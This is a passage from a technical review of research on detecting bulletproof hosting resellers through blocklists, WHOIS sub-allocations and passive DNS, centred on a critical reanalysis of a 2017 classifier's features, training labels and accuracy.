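A single machine can also put several addresses on a blocklist. If a provider gives a hacked machine a new address every few days, the old ones may stay listed after the machine stops using them. *Quantifying the impact of blocklisting in the age of address reuse* (2020) examined 151 public blocklists for addresses that pass from one user to another or that several people use at once.

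Blocklist maintainers sometimes list a whole range after finding a few bad addresses in it. All 16 addresses in a /28 then count as bad, even if the maintainer saw abuse from only three. The 16 listings come from one maintainer's judgment about the range, so they aren't 16 independent pieces of evidence.

Shared hosting, where many unrelated websites sit on one address, causes a different kind of error. An address with 500 websites is more likely to be listed than an address with one, and providers often put their shared web servers next to each other. According to *Uncovering IP Address Hosting Types Behind Malicious Websites* (2021), 95.2 percent of the malicious websites in its data were on regular hosting addresses, and 97.1 percent of those shared an address with unrelated harmless sites. Suppose 1,000 of the provider's blocks contain shared web servers, and 10 percent of the addresses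 in those blocks are listed. The provider's overall rate could still be 0.5 percent, but about 68 of those blocks would have four or more listed addresses.

A cluster is therefore a decent reason to investigate a block, but the 1-in-a-million figure greatly overstates the evidence. It would be better to compare the block with blocks that honest customers are known to run at the same provider, since those also have shared servers and careless administrators.

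### Where a block begins and ends

The odds also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries. Four listed addresses are remarkable in a small block and unremarkable in a large one. For a provider with 1.6 million addresses, 0.5 percent of them listed, the same independent model gives:

| Addresses per block | Number of blocks | Chance of 4 or more listed | Such blocks expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
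| 8 (/29) | 200,000 | 1 in 23 million | 0.009 |
| 16 (/28) | 100,000 | 1 in 920,000 | 0.1 |
| 64 (/26) | 25,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 8 |
| 256 (/24) | 6,250 | 1 in 25 | 250 |

A reseller with four listed addresses in one /28 stands out if the analyst uses /28s, but is hard to pick out among 250 chance results if the analyst uses /24s. Even with blocks of the right size, the analyst can miss a reseller whose range straddles two of them. Each block might then contain only two of the four listed addresses, and nearly 290 of the 100,000 blocks would have two or more by chance.

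An analyst might try to avoid this by searching for any 16 consecutive addresses with four listings, wherever they start. But checking more groups of addresses raises the expected number of chance clusters from about 0.1 to 0.45. Trying several block sizes and keeping the most striking result raises it further.

Alrwais and colleagues took block boundaries from WHOIS, which works if the provider has recorded them. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Facade of IP Leasing*, tried to infer them from the websites instead. Their system, BlockFinder, compares the sets of websites found on different addresses over time. If two sites swap places between neighbouring addresses, the addresses probably belong to one customer. BlockFinder gives a pair of addresses a positive score if their websites are similar enough and a negative one if they clearly differ, and ignores pairs with too little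 information. It then chooses the boundaries that give the highest total score, with each block's score divided by its size.

Liu and colleagues compared the result with 999 address blocks from FireHOL, a public collection of blocklists. BlockFinder found 968 blocks in the same /24s, but only 1.9 percent of the FireHOL blocks matched one of them exactly. Another 87 percent lay inside a larger BlockFinder block. They attribute this to gaps in the FireHOL list. That may be right, because a maintainer who lists eight bad addresses doesn't need to check whether the customer has eight more. But BlockFinder would also produce this result if it were merging the blocks of neighbouring customers, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

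A second model in BlockFinder classifies the blocks as malicious or harmless. It was 91 percent accurate on labelled data, but 300 of the 400 labelled blocks were malicious, so classifying every block as malicious would have been 75 percent accurate. The reported specificity was 0.87, which means that 13 percent of the harmless blocks were misclassified as malicious.

The team then ran BlockFinder on about 300,000 addresses at M247, a hosting provider. It divided them into 4,672 blocks and flagged 1,101. At a false positive rate of 13 percent, it would have flagged about 600 even if every block had been harmless. The flagged blocks averaged about 32 addresses, and nearly half used only 40 percent of their addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that operators keep the rest in reserve and move a customer there when an address is blocklisted. Mahjoub's figures from OVH fit that explanation, but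 an honest small host also needs spare addresses for new customers.

### Predicting bad domains from their neighbours

More recent systems flag domain names based partly on the reputation of the addresses that host them. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) describes one that had been running since June 2022. In its data, more than 80 percent of the addresses that hosted malicious domains on a given day had also hosted them in the previous seven days. About 0.2 percent of domains in a general passive DNS sample were malicious, compared with 6.3 percent of those near a known malicious domain.

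MANTIS starts each day with about 3,000 new domains that at least five scanners on VirusTotal (a service that combines some 90 security scanners) have marked as malicious. The team removes domains that probably belong to victims of a break-in. The system then works outwards:

1. It looks up the addresses of the known bad domains in passive DNS.
2. It collects up to 200 of the most recent domains on each of those addresses.
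3. It adds the other addresses that those domains use, and links every address to its /24 and its AS.
4. A graph neural network, a model that judges each item partly by the items linked to it, decides which of the unknown domains are malicious.

The model also checks domain names for features such as a well-known brand name, and uses data on how often people look up a domain and how long an address has been in use. This extra information helps because having bad neighbours on the same address is weak evidence when harmless sites have them too. When Deniz and colleagues gave several models only the links between domains, addresses and networks, false positive rates ranged from 12.8 to 21.1 percent. With everything included, their chosen model's rate fell to 1.2 percent.

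The team could reduce false positives further by accepting more misses. At a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, MANTIS caught 95.6 percent of malicious domains. At 0.1 percent, it caught 86.9 percent, with a precision of 99.7 percent. That precision is high partly because more than a quarter of the labelled test domains were malicious. At the same error rates, precision would be about 98 percent in the neighbourhoods that MANTIS searches, where 6.3 percent of domains are malicious, and about 64 percent for domains drawn from the general sample. Searching near known bad domains therefore makes MANTIS much more precise.

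Deniz and colleagues also followed 1,000 flagged domains for 60 days and identified 12 false positives, which gives a precision of 98.8 percent. But an expert examined only domains that hadn't already been confirmed as malicious elsewhere and that still had an address and a working web page. After the 60 days, no VirusTotal scanner had flagged 177 of the domains. If all of those were harmless, precision would be about 82 percent. The true precision is probably much closer to 98.8 percent, since many of the 177 had disappeared or had almost no visitors, as abandoned attack sites would. MANTIS flagged domains registered in the past month on average less than four days after they first appeared in passive DNS, compared with more than eight days for VirusTotal.

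Kumarasinghe, Nabeel and Elvitigala (2024), in *Blocklist-Forecast*, had already used a similar approach. Their system also builds a graph of domains and the addresses that host them. It uses a neural network to turn each domain's position in the graph into a list of numbers, and a second model, a random forest, classifies the domain from those numbers. Deniz and colleagues built their own version of it for comparison and ran both systems on the same data:

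| System | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Estimated precision if 6.3% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist-Forecast | 94.2% | 94.4% | 5.9% | 52% |
| MANTIS | 99.0% | 95.6% | 0.5% | 93% |

The last column gives the precision calculated from the published error rates. The original Blocklist-Forecast may do better, because the MANTIS team had to rebuild it and tested their version on data they had collected for their own system. Nabeel worked on both systems, so a careless reconstruction is less likely.

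MANTIS is less accurate on shared infrastructure. When Deniz and colleagues included hacked domains and sites on web hosting services, the false positive rate rose from 0.5 to 4.55 percent and recall fell from 95.6 to 89.8 percent. They recommend separate detectors for hacked domains and hosted sites.

The larger difficulty in using MANTIS to find resellers is that it classifies domains and doesn't identify who rents the addresses that host them. It groups addresses by /24 because that gave the best results for domains. A reseller's /28 therefore falls into the same group as 240 other addresses, which may belong to a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst could count the flagged domains in each customer's range, but would need to know where those ranges begin and end.

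## The 2017 classifier for sub-allocated blocks

Alrwais and colleagues used WHOIS records to build the first published detector for bulletproof resellers. They took every sub-allocation they could find, measured how domain names and addresses in each one appeared and disappeared, and trained a classifier to separate bad blocks from clean ones.

### The data

From late December 2015, the team downloaded the WHOIS databases of all five regional registries every day. A single day's copy contained about 9 million address blocks, 3.4 million organisation records and 3.5 million contact-person records. The study used 25 of these copies, ten days apart, the last from 21 August 2016. It needed several copies because about a tenth of the records changed every month.

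The copies were also incomplete, except those from ARIN and APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry. RIPE NCC, for example, left out the keys that link a block to its organisation. The team filled the gaps with daily queries for individual records.

To learn what happened inside the blocks, the team collected well over a terabyte of passive DNS records from January 2015 to August 2016, along with several blocklists, including a commercial one with 4.4 million addresses listed over 14 months. They used the blocklists to label examples, check results and score the surrounding network. The classifier never counts the blocklisted addresses in a block, because European sub-allocations averaged only 130 addresses and the team considered blocklists too patchy to judge anything so small.

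### From WHOIS records to candidate blocks

The team ignored the registries' labels, which providers choose themselves, and arranged the blocks in a tree, placing each block under the next-smallest block that contains it. They counted any block with a parent as a sub-allocation. On a typical day this method identified more than 8 million sub-allocations, nearly half of them in RIPE's region.

The next step was a filter with three conditions:

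- The block must be a leaf of the tree, with no smaller block recorded inside it. Otherwise a customer's activity would also count towards the block above.
- Passive DNS must show more than 10 hostnames in it. A hostname here is a full name such as mail236.viralmoneyraising.net, so one registered domain can supply many.
- More than 25 percent of its addresses must appear in passive DNS. For a /28 that means at least five of the 16.

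The two numerical thresholds are averages from blocks belonging to leading hosting companies. They are meant to keep hosting blocks and drop those used for offices or home connections.

The team gives an example from ColoCrossing's address space, with four sub-allocations in one branch of the tree. Two are excluded because they contain smaller blocks, and a third, held by the hosting company Hudson Valley Host, is excluded because passive DNS has no records for it. The fourth is the /28 with the 13 numbered mail servers and similar hostnames, which barely passes the hostname test. The classifier flagged it, although by then the customer's record had disappeared from WHOIS.

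An average of 192,000 blocks per snapshot passed the filter, only 2 to 3 percent of all sub-allocations. Many of the others were presumably never used for hosting, but the filter also removed most of the best-confirmed bad blocks. Edrop entries had matched 164 WHOIS blocks in July 2016, but only 15 Edrop blocks were left for training. Some of the missing ones may have been parents of smaller blocks. Others could have been the kind of block the team was looking for, such as a /29 with one botnet control server and two or three domain names, which the filter removes before classification.

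### Finding the owner

WHOIS records often mix the customer's contact details with the provider's. To find out who manages a block, the team collected every name, email address, street address and phone number attached to it, then deleted whatever also appeared in the records of the larger blocks containing it. If an email address, a person or an organisation remained, they treated those details as the owner's. Otherwise, they assumed the provider managed the block.

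Suppose a block's record lists the organisation Blue Server Ltd, the email address sales@blueserver.example and the provider's abuse address. The method removes the abuse address because it also appears in the parent block's record. It keeps the other two entries and identifies Blue Server Ltd as the owner.

The team then merged owners who shared an email address, an email domain or an organisation name, even across registries. They ignored the domains of public services such as Gmail, and the most common 5 percent of email addresses, which tended to belong to providers' account managers. This would connect the two organisation records of the team's own front business. But it works only if the reseller reuses its details, and the team could easily have invented a second set for the second provider.

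Ownership plays no part in the classifier's decision. The team used it afterwards, to study who held the flagged blocks.

### The assumption that providers keep honest records

Alrwais and colleagues assume that providers are honest and correctly record the blocks they delegate to resellers. If a provider doesn't, the method can't detect a bulletproof reseller in its network. They also assume that honest resellers won't give a bulletproof operator stable hosting further down the chain.

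Both providers that leased servers to the team had recorded the blocks, and the team's early checks suggested that many abused providers did the same. The team adds that if a provider stopped keeping proper records, this could be a sign of complicity and might justify action against the whole provider.

That last argument is hard to accept, at least in Europe, because nobody suggests that all the holders of the 19,000 allocations without customer assignments protect criminals. A reseller may also rent single servers like any retail customer, and then an honest provider often has no block to record. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) later sampled servers sold through a bulletproof host that police had seized, and found a sub-allocation in WHOIS for only 24 percent of them.

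Even a correct record may not help the classifier much. If the record contains the provider's own contact details, as Schmidt said RIPE NCC allows, the owner-finding step would delete them as duplicates and conclude that the provider manages the block. If it is one of the shared records that Dall'Ara announced, the classifier would treat it as a single block and average a bulletproof customer's activity with that of its neighbours.

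### The 14 features

For each block that passes the filter, the system calculates 14 numbers. Six of them, marked with an asterisk, were new.

| Source | What the features measure |
|---|---|
| WHOIS | Size of the block; days since its registration |
| BGP Ranking | Reputation of the surrounding network |
| Passive DNS: hostnames | Lookups per day; hostnames per day; daily turnover of hostnames*; age of hostnames |
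| Passive DNS: addresses | Addresses in use per day; daily turnover of addresses*; how long an address stays in continuous use*; age of addresses; two measures of how much of the block is in use* |
| Passive DNS: whole block | Days with any activity, as a share of the block's age* |

The classifier divides most of the passive DNS numbers by the block's size or age. Eight active addresses fill a /29 but take up only 3 percent of a /24, so the raw count would mostly reflect the block's size.

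The two WHOIS features are based on the expectation that bulletproof operators don't stay long. The team writes that these operators' blocks tend to last a few months. In the smaller of its two training sets, though, the bad blocks were about 1,000 days old on average, compared with 3,000 for the clean ones. A few very old blocks could pull the average up, but almost three years doesn't fit well with operators who leave after a few months. The reputation feature is a weak hint, for the same reasons as any score for a whole provider.

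The argument for the passive DNS features is stronger. Bulletproof operators often hide the main server behind layers of front-end websites, proxies and servers that redirect visitors. Many also use fast flux, constantly changing the IP addresses that a domain name points to. These techniques all require domain names, so they leave records in passive DNS.

Turnover should be high because criminal customers come and go faster than ordinary ones. An operator could reduce it by keeping each customer's names in place longer, but then the names would be more likely to end up on blocklists. It could also turn away the customers who go through the most domains, but it would lose revenue.

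In the /28 with the mail servers, nine of the 13 hostnames first appeared between 8 and 10 May 2015, and seven of those had disappeared by the end of 10 May. This looks like the pattern the turnover feature was designed to find, but over the 19 months of records it averages only about one arrival or departure a month, so other features probably did more to get this block flagged.

Operators also have a financial reason to use every address in a block, since they pay for all of them. To make its blocks look half empty, an operator would have to rent twice as many addresses for the same number of customers. In the Spamhaus records that the team used as examples of malicious blocks, 60 percent of bulletproof services used every address in their blocks.

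BlockFinder flagged many half-empty blocks at M247, which suggests the opposite. Both findings could be right if an operator uses only a few addresses at a time but uses all of them over a year. In that case, the feature would depend heavily on how long the researchers watched the blocks.

A feature can be hard to fake and still be of little use for distinguishing a criminal host from an honest competitor. A small, honest budget host also wants to fill every address it pays for, and its customers also leave often. If bulletproof operators and honest budget hosts have similar turnover, the operators have no reason to hide theirs.

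### Buying from bulletproof sellers

To get examples directly from sellers, the team looked for advertisements on underground forums and contacted the sellers through their websites, by email or through chat programs. They asked for free test addresses first, and normally bought nothing if the seller provided them. Between November 2015 and September 2016, they obtained addresses from 14 sellers. Two supplied only free tests, and the team paid the other 12 a total of $1,155.

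The purchases ranged from $12 for shared hosting that allowed copyright infringement to $350 for a virtual server for botnets, with fast flux. The team found one seller in Spamhaus's Register of Known Spam Operations (ROKSO), a set of files on professional spammers, and used the chat number listed there to buy a $186 server for botnets and spam.

Some purchase attempts failed. A Russian seller asked how the buyers had heard of the service and why they couldn't speak Russian. It accepted a Bitcoin payment, then refunded it within minutes because it took the buyers for security researchers. The sample therefore leans towards sellers who were willing to serve English-speaking strangers. Five of the 14 sellers still appeared to be operating when Noroozian and colleagues checked for their 2019 paper.

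The 37 addresses from these sellers were in 21 sub-allocations. These were the only examples for which the team had the operator's own statement that it tolerated abuse. The team still used all 21 for testing instead of training because, as with the purchase in Amazon's address space, one bad address wasn't enough to label a whole block bad.

### Labelled blocks and the two training sets

Nearly all the examples of bad blocks came from ROKSO, Spamhaus's register of spam operations. On 6 July 2016, the team copied the address ranges that Spamhaus listed as still in use by these operations, and kept those that exactly matched a sub-allocation in WHOIS. After filtering, 876 blocks remained, and Edrop supplied the other 15. The team also collected 862 blocks from ROKSO's archive of ranges no longer in use, but used them only for testing because their WHOIS records might already describe a new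 holder.

The team took its clean examples from a ranking of the top 500 hosting companies. If a company had an entry in Spamhaus's database of internet providers, the team marked its blocks as "noisy", meaning probably clean but less certain. They also tried the networks behind 50,000 popular websites, but found so many adult and pirate sites there that they kept those blocks for testing too.

From these examples they put together two training sets:

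| Blocks | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad: Edrop | 15 | 15 |
| Bad: ROKSO, current | 876 | 876 |
| Clean: top 100 hosts | 67 | 67 |
| Clean: top 500 hosts | 112 | – |
| Clean but noisy: top 100 hosts | – | 751 |
| **Share of bad blocks** | **83%** | **52%** |

Set A has cleaner labels but few clean blocks. Set B is balanced, but it includes companies that Spamhaus had on file.

Many of the classifier's malicious examples may not be bulletproof hosting, which would affect what it learns. Only 10 of the 110 operations on ROKSO ran bulletproof hosting, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 876 blocks came from those ten or from the whole register. If they came from the whole register, most of them are blocks where spammers ran their own campaigns rather than reselling servers to other criminals. Edrop was also mixed. Spamhaus (2024) describes it as a list of sub-allocated ranges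 that were hijacked or leased by professional spammers, bulletproof hosts or cybercrime operations.

The clean examples also fit the problem poorly. An analyst needs to tell a bulletproof reseller from an honest small reseller at the same provider, but the classifier learned to tell known spam operations from blocks that belong to major hosting companies, which is much easier. Alrwais and colleagues acknowledge that their best labels may be skewed towards extreme cases.

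Anyone repeating the work today would also need new labels. Spamhaus merged Edrop into its main list of criminal address ranges in April 2024, because most organisations now sublease addresses temporarily from brokers and the division between direct and sub-allocated ranges was no longer useful.

### Two algorithms

The team tried two standard methods on each set. A support vector machine treats each example's 14 numbers as a point in 14-dimensional space and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between bad and clean examples. A random forest builds decision trees, 100 in this case, each from a random sample of the examples. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the block is younger than a certain age, and the forest classifies the block by a vote of all the trees.

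They tested each combination by cross-validation, splitting the examples into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until every part had served as the test. The random forest did better overall. Its results with Set B were the paper's headline figures, 98 percent recall and a 1.5 percent false discovery rate.

The random forest flagged about 40,000 blocks in the WHOIS snapshot of 12 July 2016 when trained on Set A and 20,000 when trained on Set B. Both sets contain the same 891 bad blocks, so the difference came from their clean examples. The team chose Set B for the full study because it gave fewer false positives.

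### What the scan flagged

Across all 25 snapshots, the classifier flagged 39,000 different blocks in 3,200 networks. About 20,000 were flagged at any one time, roughly a tenth of the blocks that had passed the filter. The classifier flagged 17,000 of the 39,000 in the first snapshot and the others after an average of 130 days, once passive DNS had recorded enough activity.

The flags were concentrated, with 50 networks accounting for more than half. Five of the 15 networks with the most flagged blocks show how much the results varied:

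| Network | Type | Blocks flagged | Share of its sub-allocations | Owners of flagged blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Tech | Data centre | 2,835 | 51% | 908 |
| AT&T | Internet provider | 785 | 0.06% | 774 |
| Psychz Networks | Hosting company | 717 | 22% | 693 |
| TOT | Internet provider | 687 | 71% | 2 |
| OVH | Data centre | 286 | 0.4% | 157 |

The team found many online reports that Peg Tech and Psychz had ignored abuse complaints. These reports support the flags but don't show that either company knew what its customers were doing. AT&T and OVH seem to be large companies with a small share of bad customers or false alarms. TOT, a Thai internet provider, is harder to explain. Nearly three-quarters of its blocks were flagged, but they had only two owners, so hundreds of criminal tenants seem unlikely. The blocks may have served ordinary internet connections, where addresses change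 hands often enough to resemble criminal turnover.

Six of the top 15 networks on the list were internet providers of this kind. Eight of the 15 used addresses from ARIN's region, whereas 12 of the 14 bulletproof sellers had supplied addresses registered with RIPE NCC. The sample of sellers is small, but one would expect this difference if the classifier had learned to find spam operations more than the hosts that advertise on forums.

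The team identified an owner for about 28,000 of the flagged blocks, and merging the contact details left 19,000 owners. About half were private customers whose WHOIS records gave only a name. A flag doesn't show whether an owner is a reseller, so the team visited the websites of the 15 owners with the most flagged blocks. They judged three to be resellers and three not to be, and couldn't classify the other nine. The 39,000 flagged blocks are therefore only suspected to be bad, and the number of bulletproof resellers among their owners is unknown.

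### Recycled blocks

While examining individual providers, the team noticed that some kept taking blocks away from one customer and giving them to another. A provider might do this to let a block's bad reputation fade under an honest customer. To measure it, they calculated a recycling rate for each network and averaged it over the snapshots:

recycling rate = (blocks added + blocks dropped) / total blocks

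Dropped blocks lasted an average of 120 days overall. Blocks at data centres lasted 121 days, compared with 630 at internet providers. The network behind the hosting company Bacloud had the highest rate, 19.7 percent per ten-day snapshot, and its dropped blocks had lasted an average of 45 days.

The team wanted the rate to allow for legitimate growth, but the formula doesn't. A provider with 100 blocks has a rate of about 20 percent whether it drops 10 and adds 10 or signs up 20 new customers and loses none. A legitimate data centre that rents servers by the month will also have a high rate.

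Four of the five networks with the most recycling had ten or fewer flagged blocks. Peg Tech, which had the most flagged blocks, had a recycling rate of zero. This might mean that recycling has little to do with bulletproof hosting. But it could also be the result of successful evasion. The classifier takes an average of 130 days to flag a block, so a block that lasts 120 days may be gone before it is flagged. The scan results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

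ColoCrossing is the team's main example. It had a recycling rate of 3.5 percent and a history of abuse complaints, yet the classifier flagged only 44 of its roughly 7,000 sub-allocations. The team found that ColoCrossing passed blocks among several hosting brands. When the team bought a reseller package from Hudson Valley Host and paid in Bitcoin, the invoice listed ColoCrossing's parent company, Velocity Servers, and ColoCrossing's address. Two other brands, ServerMania and Chicago VPS, had WHOIS records with the same contact email as Hudson Valley Host. The team thought that passing blocks between brands kept them from being detected, but said it was unclear whether that was the purpose.

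### Domains that moved together

A reseller can invent a new company name for every provider, but it still has to take its customers with it. The team therefore looked for resellers by tracking where hostnames moved, without relying on contact details. They built a graph in which each flagged block is a point, and joined two blocks if more than half of the hostnames in one had moved to the other. Blocks connected directly or through other blocks form a group.

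If block A has 20 hostnames in January and 11 of them are on block B by March, A and B are linked. If most of B's hostnames then move to block C at another provider, all three blocks belong to one group, even if WHOIS lists three different owners.

The method produced 592 groups. The largest covered 35 blocks in three networks, under two registries. Most of its 841 hostnames served as control servers for spyware, and its records ran from January 2011 to May 2016. A group of eight blocks contained control servers for mobile phone malware and lasted two years.

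This is the most promising part of the study for finding resellers because it follows something the operator can't easily change, but it doesn't distinguish a reseller from a single large customer. Two of the five groups that the team describes in detail had thousands of hostnames built on one pattern, such as 713811.xyz and 939211.xyz. The team thought each of these groups more likely belonged to a private customer, since a host with many clients should have a variety of names. An honest host that moved to a new data centre would also create a group if the classifier had wrongly flagged both its old and new blocks.

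The team also followed individual hostnames and found 1.6 million, in the part of the data they had processed, that had moved between at least two flagged blocks. On average, these used three blocks and survived for 6.7 months. One domain linked to the Pushdo botnet passed through at least ten blocks in just under a year, which shows that blocking one address at a time achieves little.

Of the 260 million hostnames on flagged blocks, 87.7 percent lasted an average of one day. The team took this as a sign of widespread fast flux, but some legitimate services also generate hostnames automatically and use each one only once. Only 115,000 of the hostnames, or about one in 2,300, were on the commercial blocklist. Nearly all of those were tied to malware, spyware or botnet control, which are the list's main focus.

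## How accurate the 2017 classifier is

In cross-validation on their clearest examples, Alrwais and colleagues' random forest, trained on the balanced Set B, had 98 percent recall and a 1.5 percent false discovery rate. It missed one bad block in 50, and about one in 67 of the blocks it flagged was flagged wrongly. The classifier did much worse on the blocks they had kept out of training.

### Testing on the clearest examples

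The headline figures mean that the classifier found about 873 of the 891 bad blocks in Set B and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 818 clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.6 percent.

The false discovery rate, the share of flagged blocks that are actually clean, depends heavily on the mix of bad and clean blocks. With Set A, the random forest wrongly flagged 11.7 percent of the clean blocks, or about 21 of 179. Its false discovery rate was only 2.3 percent because Set A has five bad blocks for every clean one. The rate would be far higher among real address blocks, most of which are presumably clean.

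Cross-validation probably also made the task too easy. One spam operation can hold many blocks, often at the same provider and with similar hostnames. A random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so the classifier can do well because the test blocks resemble training blocks from the same operation. Alrwais and colleagues don't mention keeping each operation's blocks together. A stricter test would use only operations and providers that were absent from the training data.

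### Harder tests

The team then ran the classifier on labelled blocks that it hadn't used for training:

| Test blocks | Number | Should it flag them? | Flagged after training on Set B | Flagged after training on Set A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, bad | 891 | Yes | 98% | 96% |
| Cross-validation, clean | 818 (B), 179 (A) | No | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Containing addresses from bulletproof sellers | 21 | Probably | 33% | 67% |
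| Archived Spamhaus listings | 862 | Mostly | 55% | 53% |
| Top 500 hosts, clean | 112 | No | 43% | In training set |
| Top 500 hosts, noisy | 43 | Probably not | 2.4% | 24% |
| Popular websites, noisy | 2,238 | Mostly not | 4.5% | 16% |

The purchased addresses come closest to what a user of the classifier wants to find, since each came from a seller who openly tolerated abuse. The Set B version flagged only 7 of the 21 blocks. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 15 to 57 percent, still far below 98 percent. Some of the 14 misses may have been correct decisions, because a block with one criminal customer and 200 honest ones arguably shouldn't be flagged. The classifier still did better than chance. It flagged about a tenth of all the blocks it examined, and flagging a tenth at random would have caught about two of the 21.

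When trained on Set A, the classifier caught twice as many, 14, but it also flagged twice as many blocks in the full scan. It did no better than the Set B version on the archived Spamhaus listings. Some of the listed blocks had probably passed to honest customers before the test, so the 55 percent figure understates recall for blocks that criminals still controlled, by an unknown amount.

All 48 of the wrongly flagged blocks behind the 43 percent error rate on clean hosts belonged to one cloud provider, LanLogic, and dated from 1997. The team attributes the errors to the blocks' age, reasoning that blocks so old have had many customers, some of whom were bound to be abusive. This is only partly convincing, because the team's passive DNS records began in January 2015, so most of those earlier customers can have had little effect on the features. It seems at least as likely that something about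 LanLogic's ordinary business resembled criminal hosting.

The classifier made the same mistake on 48 LanLogic blocks and flagged none of the other 64 blocks in that set, so the false positive rate would have been zero without LanLogic. A false positive rate measured on a few dozen hosting companies can change completely when one company is added or removed.

The set based on popular websites included many adult and pirate sites. In the blocks the classifier flagged from that set, an average of 1 percent of hostnames and 3 percent of addresses were on blocklists. Some of those flags may have been justified, so the 4.5 percent error rate is better read as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

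These percentages apply only to blocks that passed the team's initial filter. Only 15 of the 164 Edrop blocks remained, so even a perfect classifier would have found about 9 percent of the 164. Allowing for larger blocks that the team excluded because they contained others, the filter could still easily reduce recall more than the classifier does.

### Checking the flagged blocks

To estimate how many of the roughly 20,000 flags in the July 2016 scan were right, which labelled examples can't show, the team investigated randomly chosen flagged blocks by hand until they had reached a verdict on 20. One of the 20 was a false positive.

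With one error in 20 blocks, the true share of false positives could be anywhere from almost zero to about 25 percent. A bigger problem is that the team replaced any block they couldn't classify, and they don't report how often this happened. If they replaced 20 blocks, they confirmed abuse in only 19 of the 40 they examined. The replaced blocks were probably legitimate more often than the rest, since an investigator can prove abuse by finding a phishing page but has no comparable way to prove that a quiet block is harmless.

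The team also counted 2,612 flagged blocks that looked most likely to be mistakes: those belonging to educational institutions or to Akamai (a large content delivery company), those registered before 2000, and those with only one registered domain. They calculated that the false discovery rate would be 4 percent if all of these were errors. It's unclear how they got that figure, because 2,612 is 13 percent of 20,000 and 6.7 percent of the 39,000 blocks flagged over the whole study. The count also isn't an upper limit on errors, because it leaves out any mistakes among the other flagged blocks.

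For indirect evidence, the team looked up 570 million hostnames from the flagged and labelled blocks. Far more of the names had stopped working in the flagged blocks than in the clean ones. Criminal customers would produce this pattern, but the classifier would tend to find dead names even where the customers were honest, because it selects blocks partly for high turnover and short-lived hostnames. Flagged blocks also had more blocklisted addresses and hostnames than clean ones, which is better evidence, although many flagged blocks had none.

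Many of the flagged blocks also had large numbers of hostnames under very few registered domains. This was less common in the labelled blocks the classifier learned from, both clean and malicious, so the error rates measured on those blocks may not apply to the scan.

Finally, the team checked which blocks had later disappeared from WHOIS:

| Blocks | Later removed from WHOIS |
|---|---|
| Known bad | 78% |
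| Flagged by the classifier | 5.5% |
| Clean | 3.3% |
| Clean, without one provider (XLHost) | 0.76% |

The flagged blocks disappeared from WHOIS at a rate much closer to that of the clean blocks than to that of the known bad ones. If the bad blocks among them disappeared as often as the known bad ones, and the rest as often as the clean ones, only about 3 percent of the flagged blocks would be bad, or 6 percent without XLHost. That is surely too low, because the known bad blocks were on a Spamhaus list, which gives a provider a strong reason to cancel the customer, whereas a reseller that nobody has noticed can keep its block. Removal from WHOIS is therefore a poor measure of precision, but it gives almost no support to the claim that most of the flags were right.

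### How many of the 20,000 flags were right

Alrwais and colleagues don't calculate precision for the full scan from their error rates. The following estimate is not theirs, but it uses their figures. Let *N* be the 192,000 blocks examined in an average scan, *F* the 20,000 flags, *r* the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *B* the unknown number of bad blocks. The flags consist of the bad blocks that the classifier finds and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

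*F* = *rB* + *f*(*N* − *B*)

Solving for *B* gives

*B* = (*F* − *fN*) / (*r* − *f*)

and precision is *rB* / *F*. With 98 percent recall and a 1.6 percent false positive rate, *B* is about 17,600. The classifier would find 17,200 of those, so 86 percent of its flags would be correct. Higher false positive rates quickly reduce this:

| False positive rate | Source of the rate | Bad blocks | Correct flags | Precision |
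|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Cross-validation | 17,600 | 17,200 | 86% |
| 4.5% | Popular websites | 12,100 | 11,900 | 60% |
| 6.3% | All three clean test sets combined | 8,600 | 8,400 | 42% |
| 10.4% | All 20,000 flags are false | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The rate in the last row was calculated rather than measured, by dividing 20,000 by 192,000. At that rate, false positives alone would account for every flag. For precision to match the headline 98.5 percent, the false positive rate in the scan would have to be below 0.2 percent, about a ninth of the rate in cross-validation.

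The manual sample is evidence against the lower rows. At 86 percent precision, a random sample of 20 would contain about three errors on average, and the team would find one or none about a fifth of the time. At 60 percent, it would contain about eight, and the team would find one or none about once in 1,900 tries. These odds assume the team didn't replace any of the blocks it sampled. If it set aside many blocks as undecidable, 60 percent is still possible.

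The choice of clean examples, however, suggests that the real false positive rate may have been higher than in the tests. In work on predicting malicious domains, Deniz and colleagues argue that detectors trained with popular websites as their harmless examples inevitably produce many false positives in practice, partly because lists of popular sites leave out harmless sites with little traffic. They added obscure domains to their own clean set, including some from business directories. The 2017 clean sets have a similar gap, since they probably contain few honest one-person resellers.

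Lower recall would barely change the precision estimates, because the number of flagged blocks is already known, but it would mean that the classifier missed many more bad blocks. At a false positive rate of 1.6 percent, the classifier would have missed about 350 bad blocks with 98 percent recall, and more than 14,000 with the 55 percent recall from the archived listings.

All these estimates count any abusive block as a correct flag, whether it belonged to a bulletproof reseller, a spammer renting for himself or a careless host. Precision for resellers alone must be lower, but the published tests don't show by how much.

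### Blocks that disappear before the classifier flags them

Accuracy also depends on how soon a detector flags a block. The classifier took an average of 130 days after its first scan to flag one, while blocks that providers dropped had lasted an average of 120 days.

Two averages aren't enough to work out how many blocks escaped. If a block were equally likely to be dropped on any day, whatever its age, and the average life were 120 days, about a third of blocks would last long enough to be flagged after 130 days. The actual share could be higher or lower, because both averages are underestimates. The 120-day figure leaves out blocks that were still registered when the study ended, and the 130-day figure leaves out blocks that vanished before the classifier could flag them.

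The classifier flagged only 44 of about 7,000 blocks at ColoCrossing, which the team blames on this kind of delay. They think the company moved blocks around too fast to leave much history in passive DNS. But ColoCrossing's dropped blocks had lasted an average of 200 days, well beyond the average delay, so delay can't be the whole explanation.

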